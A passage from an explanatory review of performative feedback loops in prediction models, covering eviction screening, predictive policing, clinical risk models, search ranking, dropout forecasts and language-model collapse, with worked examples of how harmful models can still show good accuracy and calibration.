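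Collinson and colleagues also show how easy it is to blame an eviction for problems that came before it. When they compared evicted tenants in Cook County with similar renters who had never been in court, eviction appeared to cut quarterly earnings by about $1,600. The figure fell to about $1,000 when they compared evicted tenants with other tenants in court. The estimates based on random assignment, which average the two cities, are much smaller. A vendor who compares people with and without an eviction record is making the first and crudest of these comparisons.

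### How well one missed payment predicts the next

The remaining explanation is that tenants' money problems persist, so an old record predicts a new case without causing it. We can't test this with court files, because they omit every missed payment that a landlord tolerated. Humphries and colleagues obtained ledgers from property managers that include these missed payments. The ledgers cover 5,809 tenancies between 2015 and 2019, mostly in Chicago and all in low-income neighborhoods.

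Half of these tenants fell at least a month behind at some point. The table shows what happened next.

| Tenant's situation | Later repaid everything owed | Share of later rent paid | Stayed a year and missed at most two months' rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just moved in | – | 88% | 44% |
| First fell 1 month behind | 39% | 78% | 21% |
| First fell 2 months behind | 11% | 59% | 8% |
| First fell 3 months behind | 3% | 42% | 4% |

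A single missed month of rent is not a very reliable warning sign, since almost four in ten tenants who missed one caught up completely. More could probably have done so, because tenants whose landlords evicted them had no chance to catch up. Very few tenants who owed three months' rent recovered.

Humphries and colleagues estimated that filing for eviction costs a landlord the equivalent of two to three months' rent, on top of about two months with an empty apartment. Most landlords in the data waited to file until a tenant owed at least two months' rent. The researchers then modeled the landlord's choice between filing and waiting to estimate what evicted tenants would have paid had they stayed. They concluded that 15 percent would have paid at least ten of the next twelve months' rent. This figure comes from a simulation because the payments evicted tenants would have made can't be observed.

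An eviction filing by one of these landlords is therefore fairly strong evidence that the tenant would have kept missing rent in that apartment. This applies much less to Dana, whose landlord sues whenever rent is a week late. She would probably not count as a month behind in the ledgers.

The prediction also covers only one apartment and one year, while a record can follow a tenant for seven years. Someone who couldn't pay $950 a month after losing a job may manage $800 after finding another. It is unclear how quickly the risk fades, but there is other evidence that it lasts. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (2026), Abramson fitted a model of the rental market to data on evictions, rents and homelessness. The main results depended largely on the persistence of the risks behind missed rent. That persistence alone could make old records predict new evictions, even if no landlord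 looked at them.

### The loop, link by link

The evidence for the steps in Maria's story, from a screening report through to a retrained score, varies a great deal.

There is good evidence that landlords refuse applicants because of eviction records. In So's experiment, landlords accepted fewer applicants with a record, though they had no money at stake. *Record Costs* (2024), by Eisenberg and Brantley, studied Pennsylvania tenants who had legal help and avoided a court-ordered eviction. According to a summary by Pish (2025), *New Study Shows that Tenants Whose Eviction Cases Are Won, Dismissed*, the study covered 29 tenants, and the landlord had withdrawn in 23 of the cases. Half of those who looked for a new home heard from at least one landlord that the filing was the reason for a refusal. More than half sent in ten or more applications, at a typical fee of $50 each.

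There is some evidence that refusals lead to worse housing, but it varies with how housing is measured. The Illinois study suggests that more tenants live doubled up, although that result weakens after the seasonal adjustment. It found no move to poorer neighborhoods and had no data on repairs, crowding or rent. In Pennsylvania, two-thirds of the tenants who found a new home described it as unstable or unhealthy. Nearly half of those who moved were homeless for a time, far more than the Chicago data suggest. But these tenants came to the study through legal aid organizations, many had left homes in bad repair, and there was no comparison group with sealed records. Their accounts show that worse housing can follow refusals, but they can't establish how often a record is the cause.

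The evidence is weakest for the link from worse housing to a new filing. Liao and colleagues did not measure new filings. Higher rent or lost income could each lead to one. Izenour (2026), in *Housing Studies Publishes an Article on the Impact of Eviction Filings*, reports that rents rose among the Pennsylvania tenants who went on renting, and that three-quarters had rents they could not afford. The drop in earnings that Collinson and colleagues measured adds up to about $1,300 in the first year, more than a month's rent for many of the tenants in the ledgers. However, that drop follows from an eviction order, and a tenant would face it even if the court sealed the case.

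Tenants can also face a new filing without moving, as serial filings show. Two-thirds of the Pennsylvania tenants who stayed in their homes got another eviction threat from the same landlord. Most had not looked for another place, partly because they expected landlords to refuse them. A record could lead to new filings by keeping tenants with a landlord who sues often. In Cook County, though, tenants with public cases moved more than the others, so keeping tenants in place can't have been the record's main effect there.

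The link from an eviction filing to the next report is the best measured. Two-thirds of Cook County's public cases reached the company's database, while sealing cases at filing kept almost all of them out.

For the link from new records to a retrained score, the evidence is missing, since vendors don't publish how they reuse court cases.

None of these studies follows the same tenants through every step. The Pennsylvania study covers the most steps, from an eviction filing to refusals, new housing and new threats, but it includes only 29 tenants and no scores.

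By a rough calculation, the housing part of the loop might explain about a tenth of the gap in eviction rates between tenants with and without an earlier eviction. The earlier estimate from TransUnion's figures puts that gap at about 11 evictions per 100 tenants. According to the unadjusted Illinois estimate, a public record causes 5.5 additional tenants in 100 to move within a year. If each of these moves raised the chance of another eviction by 20 percentage points, which is a generous assumption, the record would cause about 1 additional eviction per 100 tenants. Allowing for the missing and older cases might double that, while the seasonal adjustment would more than halve it. The real effect could be greater, because the calculation leaves out tenants who would have moved anyway but had to pay a larger deposit because of the record.

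Researchers could test this directly by looking up both Cook County groups in later court files and counting the tenants in each whom landlords sued again. But a tenant who moves in with a cousin often isn't on the lease, so no landlord has reason to take her to court over the rent. She would count as having no new filing, even though the old one may be why she has no lease.

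## Where else have such feedback loops been measured?

Researchers in other fields have often had better data than those who study tenant screening. For example, police patrols produce new records every day, and researchers can use a browser extension to shuffle search results at random. But most studies measure only how a prediction changes people's behavior or outcomes. Researchers usually simulate how the changed data alter the next model, or work it out in theory.

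| Setting | What researchers did | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Fed extra crimes from patrolled areas back into a forecasting program | Simulation | Forecasts favored those areas more and more |
| Policing | Compared areas that police were and weren't told to patrol | Field data | Serious crime fell by nearly 30% |
| Medicine | Retrained a model after its alerts had changed care | Simulation | Specificity fell by 9 to 39% |
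| Online ads | Compared clicks in the first and second slots | Field data | The first slot drew 21% more clicks |
| Education | Checked dropout forecasts against later graduation | Field data | Accurate forecasts, no reliable gain in graduation |
| Language models | Trained models on text from earlier models | Experiments and proofs | Rare text disappeared without enough real data |

### Patrols that find the crime that sends more patrols

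PredPol, a US company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that tells police where to patrol. It divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and forecasts each square's crime rate with a formula from earthquake research:

rate at time t = μ + sum of θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over past crimes

Here μ is the square's long-run rate and tᵢ is the time of a past crime. Each crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at rate ω. The formula uses only recorded crimes, so if officers find more crime in a square because they are there more often, its forecast rises.

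In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, but a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

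That result shows the algorithm reproducing a bias in the records, without any feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap between forecasts for targeted areas and other areas then grew over the year. Because they assumed the 20 percent increase, the simulation shows that a loop can form but not how strong it is in Oakland.

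Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drugs because a survey offered an independent comparison, and that their argument applies to any biased police data. Their reply is fair with respect to bias, but the strength of the loop probably depends on the crime, because police discover much drug possession themselves, while victims usually report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby.

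### The urn model and its correction

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how far such a loop can go. In their model, one officer visits either neighborhood A or neighborhood B each day. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

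If crime is equally common in both neighborhoods, the long-run split of patrols depends only on chance and the starting counts. Oakland's two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. With those starting counts, the split would stay close to 62 to 38 even if the two areas had identical crime rates.

If the rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the neighborhood with more crime. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, a proportional split would be about 48 to 52, but the model settles on 0 to 100. This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each color would need about 3.5 trillion balls at those rates before 90 percent of them were black. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, it would need about 9,000. Discarding old records can speed this up, because each new crime then makes up a larger share of the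 data.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come from both neighborhoods wherever the officer is. Estimated drug use in Oakland's two busiest areas implies that the first should get 56.7 percent of patrols. It ends up with all of them if only discovered crimes count, and with 59.9 percent if reported and discovered crimes count equally. When the same area is paired with a randomly chosen quieter one, equal counting gives it 65.9 percent of patrols instead of the 61.0 percent implied by drug use. Reports therefore prevent the runaway loop in this model but leave an error of 3 to 5 percentage points.

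To remove the error, Ensign and colleagues propose that developers discard some of the discovered crimes, leaving out a larger share from neighborhoods that police visit more often. Suppose A gets 900 of every 1,000 visits, B gets 100, and officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to either. The raw data contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Developers keep each crime from A with a probability of 10 percent, B's share of the visits, and each crime from B with a probability of 90 percent, A's share. On average, nine crimes remain from each neighborhood, which matches their equal crime rates.

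This wastes most of the data. Developers could instead keep every crime and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places. In simulations of the urn and PredPol's algorithm, this weighting brought patrols close to the proportional split, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. The weighting changes only the input data, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

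The correction fails if police never visit a neighborhood, because there is nothing to reweight. It also assumes that discovered and reported crimes track the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work as a result. A similar correction for eviction records would give less weight to filings from landlords who sue every late tenant, but a screening vendor would first have to learn how readily each landlord sues.

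### What happened when police used the forecasts

The Oakland simulation and the urn model both assume that patrols find crime without preventing it. If patrols deter crime, they can reduce recorded crime and make the forecast self-negating.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides field evidence of such a feedback loop from a US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which changed the map squares it flagged. The software kept generating a list from the old inputs in the background, so Jabri could compare the squares on that list before the change, when officers saw it, with those on it afterward, when they didn't.

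Sending officers to a square cut serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 flagged squares per shift, or nearly 30 percent of the average. Crime also fell when Jabri included the neighboring squares, so it had apparently not just moved there. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, an increase roughly equal to their average. Residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby, or officers may have heard the shots themselves.

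The software used both gunshot calls and serious crimes as inputs. The patrols increased gunshot calls but reduced serious crimes by five or six times as much, which suggests that this loop was mostly self-negating. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

The software also clearly didn't keep flagging one fixed set of squares. Of the 1,924 squares flagged at least once in about nine months, 48 percent were flagged on fewer than six day shifts. About 6 percent, or some 120 squares, were flagged on more than 100. Patrols may have kept finding crime in those squares, or the squares may simply have had a lot of it.

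The results were worse for arrests. In the patrolled squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people for these crimes did not fall proportionally. Traffic arrests of Black people also appeared to rise. A department that trained its software on arrests could therefore get a different feedback loop from one that used victims' reports.

A randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions found no such racial difference (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*). Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's areas, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. The ethnic mix of those arrested didn't differ significantly. Brantingham and Mohler were affiliated with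 PredPol.

This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately bias arrests compared with the analysts, but it is a weak test of runaway growth. Both maps drew on a crime history that both kinds of patrol had shaped, so a bias that built up under the algorithm could have affected the analysts' choices too. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also hide a loop if patrols had raised both.

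Vendors have rarely released the data that outsiders would need for a longer test. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analyzed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for dozens of police agencies and found persistent racial and income differences between the neighborhoods PredPol targeted and other neighborhoods. These could come from biased records, differences in crime, feedback or a mixture.

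Such loops can also come from sources other than software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which police use to send officers to places with many recent crimes. They replayed real Baltimore crimes over 300 simulated days and gave each officer a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood.

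Both methods developed a bias. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but the researchers warn that its bias grew faster and could become worse in the long run. Which method's bias grew fastest depended on the measure, though. In five of the eight settings, the racial gap in officers per neighborhood grew fastest under the short-term hot-spot map. In some settings the extra patrols went to white neighborhoods, unlike in Oakland. Because the simulation replayed past crimes, patrols could not deter any, so it leaves out the main effect that Jabri measured.

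### Hospital models that learn from treated patients

Hospital warnings, like the readmission forecasts in the first section, are usually meant to prevent the outcomes they predict. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated the consequences using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death, assumed that doctors acted on some of its alerts and that treatment saved some of the patients, and retrained the model on the altered records.

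They set each model to catch 90 percent of deaths. After one round of retraining, specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell by 9 to 39 percent. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients survive. If specificity falls by a quarter, from 80 to 60 percent, false alarms double from 180 to 360.

The retrained model gets worse because the data now records patients saved by treatment as survivors, even though they closely resemble those who died. To keep catching 90 percent of deaths, the model has to flag many more people who would have lived anyway. The records become more misleading as doctors respond more often and treatment works better, although more patients survive.

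A model can also make data less reliable for a different model. When Vaid and colleagues trained a mortality model after a kidney injury model was already in use, the mortality model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When both were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. Even if a hospital never retrains its mortality model, the model could become less accurate because another department installed a new warning system.

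These ranges are wide because Vaid and colleagues tried many assumptions about how often doctors act on alerts and how well treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. The study used real admissions but made-up treatment effects, much as Perdomo and colleagues made up the borrowers' reactions in their credit simulation. It therefore shows only what one round of retraining could do. To measure what retraining does in practice, a hospital would have to record which alerts staff acted on.

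### The order of search results

Online platforms can measure feedback more directly, because they can change what people see and count the clicks. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure of how much a firm can change its users' behavior by changing its algorithm. The measure can be high even if the firm doesn't use all of this power.

The paper derives a minimum for one search advertising market from an earlier study by Narayanan and Kalyanam. In that study, moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised clicks from 23.3 to 28.1 per 1,000 showings, an increase of 21 percent. The study was observational, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well it separated the effect of the slot from the appeal of the ads that tend to win it.

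Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, avoided this problem with an experiment on search engines. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, for instance by swapping the first two, and recorded which ones they clicked. Because the order was random, a systematic difference in clicks had to come from the arrangement. The experiment confirmed that a search engine can redirect web traffic by reordering its results.

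The ad figures show how a position effect could lock in a mistake. Suppose a platform puts ad A first and ad B second, although B gets 5 percent more clicks than A when shown in the same slot. A gets 28 clicks per 1,000 showings and B gets about 24. A model retrained on those clicks without correcting for position will keep A first. To overtake A, B would need a click rate more than 21 percent higher than A's in the same slot.

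This is consistent with Hardt's result that retraining can recover the order of quality, because that result assumes that clicks rise in proportion to the forecast. Here, a tiny difference between two forecasts decides which ad gets the whole advantage of the top slot. The platform could measure that advantage by randomly swapping ads, then subtract it.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment on X in which a browser extension reordered feeds to raise or lower people's exposure to posts expressing partisan animosity. This changed their feelings toward the opposing party. If a feed can shift attitudes as well as clicks, a platform that later measures what its users like is partly measuring the effect of its own ranking.

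### Accurate warnings that changed little

By contrast, the forecasts from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System seem to have had little effect on outcomes. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 features. The state wanted schools to help the students at risk, so that fewer would drop out than predicted.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. The system ranked students accurately by dropout risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

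One likely reason is that the state, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, gave schools no specific guidance on how to act on the scores. The paper also reports that the state did not systematically record what schools did. It is therefore impossible to tell whether schools ignored the warnings or offered help that didn't work.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools may not need individual scores to direct help well. Dropout risk depends heavily on a student's school and district, so the state could target support using that information alone. On this view, even a perfect forecast for each student might add little.

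Early warnings can change outcomes in education, however. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absenteeism and course failure. Both also change sooner than graduation, which may be years away when a sixth grader gets a score.

In Hardt's notation, Wisconsin's feedback b was probably close to zero. If so, old data remain a good guide to new students and developers can retrain safely, but the forecasts did little to help the students. If the schools had successfully helped most of those with high risk scores, the forecasts would have looked much less accurate.

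### Language models trained on generated text

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Some of the text it then produces ends up on the web, where developers collect data for later models. Developers also add generated text on purpose because it is cheaper than human writing and can improve a model.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training indiscriminately on generated text causes lasting damage, now known as model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behavior becomes much narrower.

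The reason is partly sampling. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 10,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the phrase. If so, a successor that learns only from these sentences and copies their frequencies exactly will never use it, and neither will any later model. After five such generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 73 percent.

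Common phrases survive, but estimates of their frequency drift. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that errors compound because each generation estimates how varied the data are from a source whose variety the previous generation had already misestimated.

Hardt's theory helps to separate this sampling problem from the feedback itself. Let P be the model's probabilities for the next word and P* those of real text. If a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text, then with unlimited data

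P(next) − P* = λ · (P − P*)

With no real text, λ is 1 and the model doesn't change, so it neither degrades nor corrects its mistakes. Degradation in this setting comes from finite samples. With 10 percent real text, λ is 0.9 and each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 rounds reduce it about tenfold. The error still approaches zero if the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity over all rounds.

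Developers often keep old data instead of replacing it. Soon after the first collapse results, researchers found that accumulating real data could stabilize training. Hardt now shows that an initial error shrinks slowly as such data accumulates. If each round adds equal amounts of real and generated text, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so a tenfold reduction takes about 100 rounds. If only 10 percent of the added text is real, it takes about 10 billion rounds. The slow correction matters less if the first model learned from plenty of good human text and had little error to correct.

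*Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), by contrast, reports that models stay stable when a high enough share of their training data is real.

Both can be true, because "collapse" has two meanings. It can mean that models get worse with every generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model that performs significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could hold steady for years and still count as collapsed by that definition, since real data can stop the decline without undoing all the harm from the generated data.

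Recent work also tries to improve the generated data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) presents a method for training models to follow instructions. In each round, the method generates many candidate questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and gets answers from a strong, verified source. Each new model starts from the original base model, rather than inheriting its predecessor's parameters, and trains on all the verified data so far.

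The generated questions still depend on earlier models, but the answers add information from outside the loop. The source of the answers therefore plays much the same role as real text in Hardt's formula, and its mistakes would be just as stable.

In these experiments and proofs, researchers know which data are real. Generated text is increasingly common on the open web and hard to distinguish from human writing, so a developer who collects web text may not know λ even roughly.

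## Why can a harmful model pass its accuracy checks?

A medical model can make patients worse off while its ranking accuracy (AUC) stays the same or even rises, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Developers who don't know how much a model has changed its own data therefore can't rely on a loss of accuracy to reveal harm.

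Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they get poor forecasts and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit and keeps giving it to patients who don't. Patients with fast-growing tumors now die even sooner, so the model becomes better at separating those who survive six months from those who don't.

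Doctors use some forecasts this way. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to try to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

### How 20 extra deaths raise the AUC

Suppose a hospital treats everyone in two groups of 100 patients. In the first group 50 survive, and in the second 70 do. A model trained on these records predicts survival rates of 50 and 70 percent. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival rate is above 60 percent. The first group loses the treatment, and only 30 of its patients survive.

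| | Forecast survival, first and second group | Actual survival, first and second group | Overall survival | AUC | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 50%, 70% | 50%, 70% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Hospital treats only the second group | 50%, 70% | 30%, 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Same rule, after retraining | 30%, 70% | 30%, 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that come from the other group. At first these shares are 70 of 120 survivors and 50 of 80 deaths, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under the new rule both shares are 70 of 100, which gives 0.70.

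Squared loss doesn't reveal the harm either. A forecast of 50 percent has a squared loss of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies, so the average stays at 0.23 despite the 20 extra deaths.

### When a higher AUC means harm

The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the model's one feature each have two possible values. Before doctors had the model, they treated either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, which means only those with one of the feature's two values. The mix of patients stays the same.

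They call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new rule than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The second definition differs from the usual meaning of a self-fulfilling prediction. A model that meets it need not be harmful, since the AUC can also rise because the treatment helps people who were already likely to do well.

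Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a rise in the AUC means that this group's outcomes have moved further in the direction the model forecast. Whether that is good depends on which group it is.

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
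| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Patients with good forecasts get the same treatment as before, so the AUC can rise only if the other patients do worse. In the last row, doctors start treating high-risk patients. If the AUC then rises, those patients' risk must have gone up, so the treatment is hurting them.

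In the first row, the treatment helps both groups and doctors take it away from the patients with poor forecasts. The rule then always does harm, and the AUC always rises. This happens however accurate the model was on old records, so a hospital can't protect itself by choosing a model that did well in earlier tests.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects to test whether a harmful model's AUC could rise only under extreme conditions. They found harmful models whose AUC rose even when treatment effects were moderate and similar in both groups. For some models, the increase exceeded 0.1. The simulation can't show how many hospitals have such a model.

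Their definition of harm also counts only the outcome that the model predicts. Some patients might prefer a slightly shorter life without the side effects of radiotherapy, and the rule could be better for them.

### Calibration reveals the harm once

In the two-group example, a calibration check would expose the change. The model forecasts 50 percent survival for the first group, but only 30 percent survive. With 100 patients, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than ranking accuracy.

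The hospital also can't tell from a failed check what went wrong. It may decide that the forecasts for the first group were too optimistic and retrain the model, which is the usual remedy. The new model forecasts 30 percent for that group, which matches the records but is still below the threshold of 60, so doctors keep withholding the treatment. The retrained model has perfect calibration, a high AUC and a lower squared loss than the original. It is also performatively stable, so the extra deaths would continue.

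*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical example of the same process in intensive care. A hospital uses a model to allocate ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and withholds it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. The model predicts 9 percent for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, who is denied ECMO and dies. After several years of such exclusions, a retrained model predicts 0 percent for similar patients. If ECMO machines improve in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now survive.

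Other hospitals that still treat such patients could provide the missing evidence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests using cases where doctors treated patients despite a poor forecast, but warns that models will influence more outcomes as their use spreads. If every hospital adopted the same cutoff, there would be no such cases left.

### A model that stays calibrated has changed little

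Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after deployment without retraining, then for each group either doctors did not change the treatment or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. This is because if a forecast of 50 percent survival was right before deployment and is still right afterward, the survival rate must still be 50 percent.

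The retrained model in the two-group example fits this theorem. The hospital was already withholding treatment from the first group when it collected the new records, so deploying the new model didn't change anyone's treatment. The model's calibration shows only that the harmful rule is still in place. The records that would reveal the harm were collected when the hospital treated everyone, so a developer who retrains only on recent data leaves them out.

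Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. If radiotherapy doesn't prolong life for patients with slow-growing tumors, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to them would stay calibrated because survival wouldn't change, and it would spare those patients the side effects.

Checking calibration after deployment without comparing against earlier records is a much weaker test. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that when forecasts influence outcomes but not features, developers can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they produce. This holds for any reaction to the forecasts, even if developers check calibration separately in many groups, as long as they can choose between forecasts at random. But these forecasts can also be the least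 accurate available, like the self-fulfilling 50 percent forecast in the second section.

### Useful models that seem to fail

Developers can make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model because its forecasts helped doctors prevent what it predicted. Suppose a model predicts a 60 percent risk of dangerously low blood pressure for each of 100 hospital patients and a 20 percent risk for each of another 100. If nobody acted on these forecasts, 80 patients would develop the problem, and the AUC would be 0.71. Instead, doctors give the first group fluids and medication, and only 30 of them develop it. The total falls to 50 patients, but the AUC falls to 0.57, and the model seems to overstate the first group's risk by a factor of two.

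If the treatment worked even better and only 10 patients in the first group developed low blood pressure, the AUC would be 0.40, which is worse than guessing, because the patients with high forecasts would be safer than the others. A hospital that stopped using the model because of this AUC could expect 50 more cases among the next 200 patients.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients outside its original data and found a low AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could be one explanation for results like this. But a model that can't predict sepsis would also have a low AUC, so a low AUC alone isn't evidence that treatment succeeded.

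Records of what doctors did can help tell these cases apart. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they rarely do, the model can't have prevented many cases. Prevention becomes a plausible explanation if clinicians usually follow the recommendations, though the hospital would still need evidence that the treatment works.

The distortion can differ between measures. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider readmission forecasts like those in the first section. Follow-up care for high-risk patients makes high-risk forecasts look worse than they are and low-risk forecasts look better than they are.

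Feng and colleagues also mention a bias that could hide the first one. Staff may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient the model has marked as high-risk, which would make its forecasts look more accurate. Similarly, a landlord who sues low-scoring tenants sooner makes their scores look accurate.

US and European drug regulators have recommended monitoring medical AI after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that this guidance mostly concerns predictive performance. A hospital that followed it could therefore keep the harmful radiotherapy model and withdraw the useful blood-pressure one.

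### Refused tenants never count as errors

The calibration check worked in the two-group example because the hospital knows how many untreated patients died. A landlord has no such information about refused applicants, so a wrong refusal never shows up as an error.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing label. Some labels exist but nobody has observed them, such as whether an untested patient has a disease. Others exist only if someone accepts the person. Whether a tenant paid the rent is the second kind, so even perfect records would lack it for someone who never moved in.

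Suppose 300 people apply for apartments, 100 each with good, middling and poor scores, and the landlord refuses everyone with a poor score. Among the tenants who move in, 5 percent of those with good scores and 15 percent of those with middling scores fail to pay, exactly as the model forecast. The model also forecast that 50 percent of the refused applicants would fail to pay.

| If this share of the refused group would have failed to pay | AUC among accepted tenants | AUC among all applicants | Good tenants refused |
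|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.50 | 95 |

The landlord's files are identical in both cases and show a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.64. In the first case, the model ranks applicants better than the 0.64 implies. In the second, it ranks them no better than chance, and the landlord has refused 95 people who would have paid.

The landlord can see the 20 accepted tenants who failed to pay, but not the refused applicants who would have paid, so all the visible errors suggest stricter screening. The landlord might notice that apartments stay empty longer, but this may not happen where many people are looking for housing.

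Retraining on accepted cases can make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that it can lead to a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would give, even when the model has no effect on anyone's behavior. In a version of their example that uses tenants, every applicant would pay, and 90 percent have an old eviction filing. The model's only adjustable number is the penalty for a filing, which can't be negative. With complete data, retraining would set the penalty to zero. But if the penalty starts above zero, the landlord accepts only people without a filing. They all pay, and retraining raises the penalty to its upper limit.

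This model is unusually rigid because it can't raise its forecast for everyone. The example therefore shows how bad retraining can get, but a real screening model would probably do less damage.

The correction described in the first section, giving extra weight to similar accepted applicants, can also fail because landlords may know things that aren't in the model's data. A landlord who accepts an applicant with a filing may have called her previous landlord and heard that the case was a mistake. Her success is then weak evidence of how refused applicants with the same record would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases the data may only narrow the estimate of a model's performance to a range. To get a single figure, researchers must also assume that the recorded features account for which labels are missing.

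### Asking experts what would have happened

Medicine has a similar gap when doctors withdraw life support, because the patient dies and nobody learns whether continued treatment would have led to recovery. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a forecast can be self-fulfilling even if it changes only how the predicted outcome happens. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors withdrew treatment. This death looks the same in the records as the death of a patient who would have recovered with treatment, so doctors can't learn from either.

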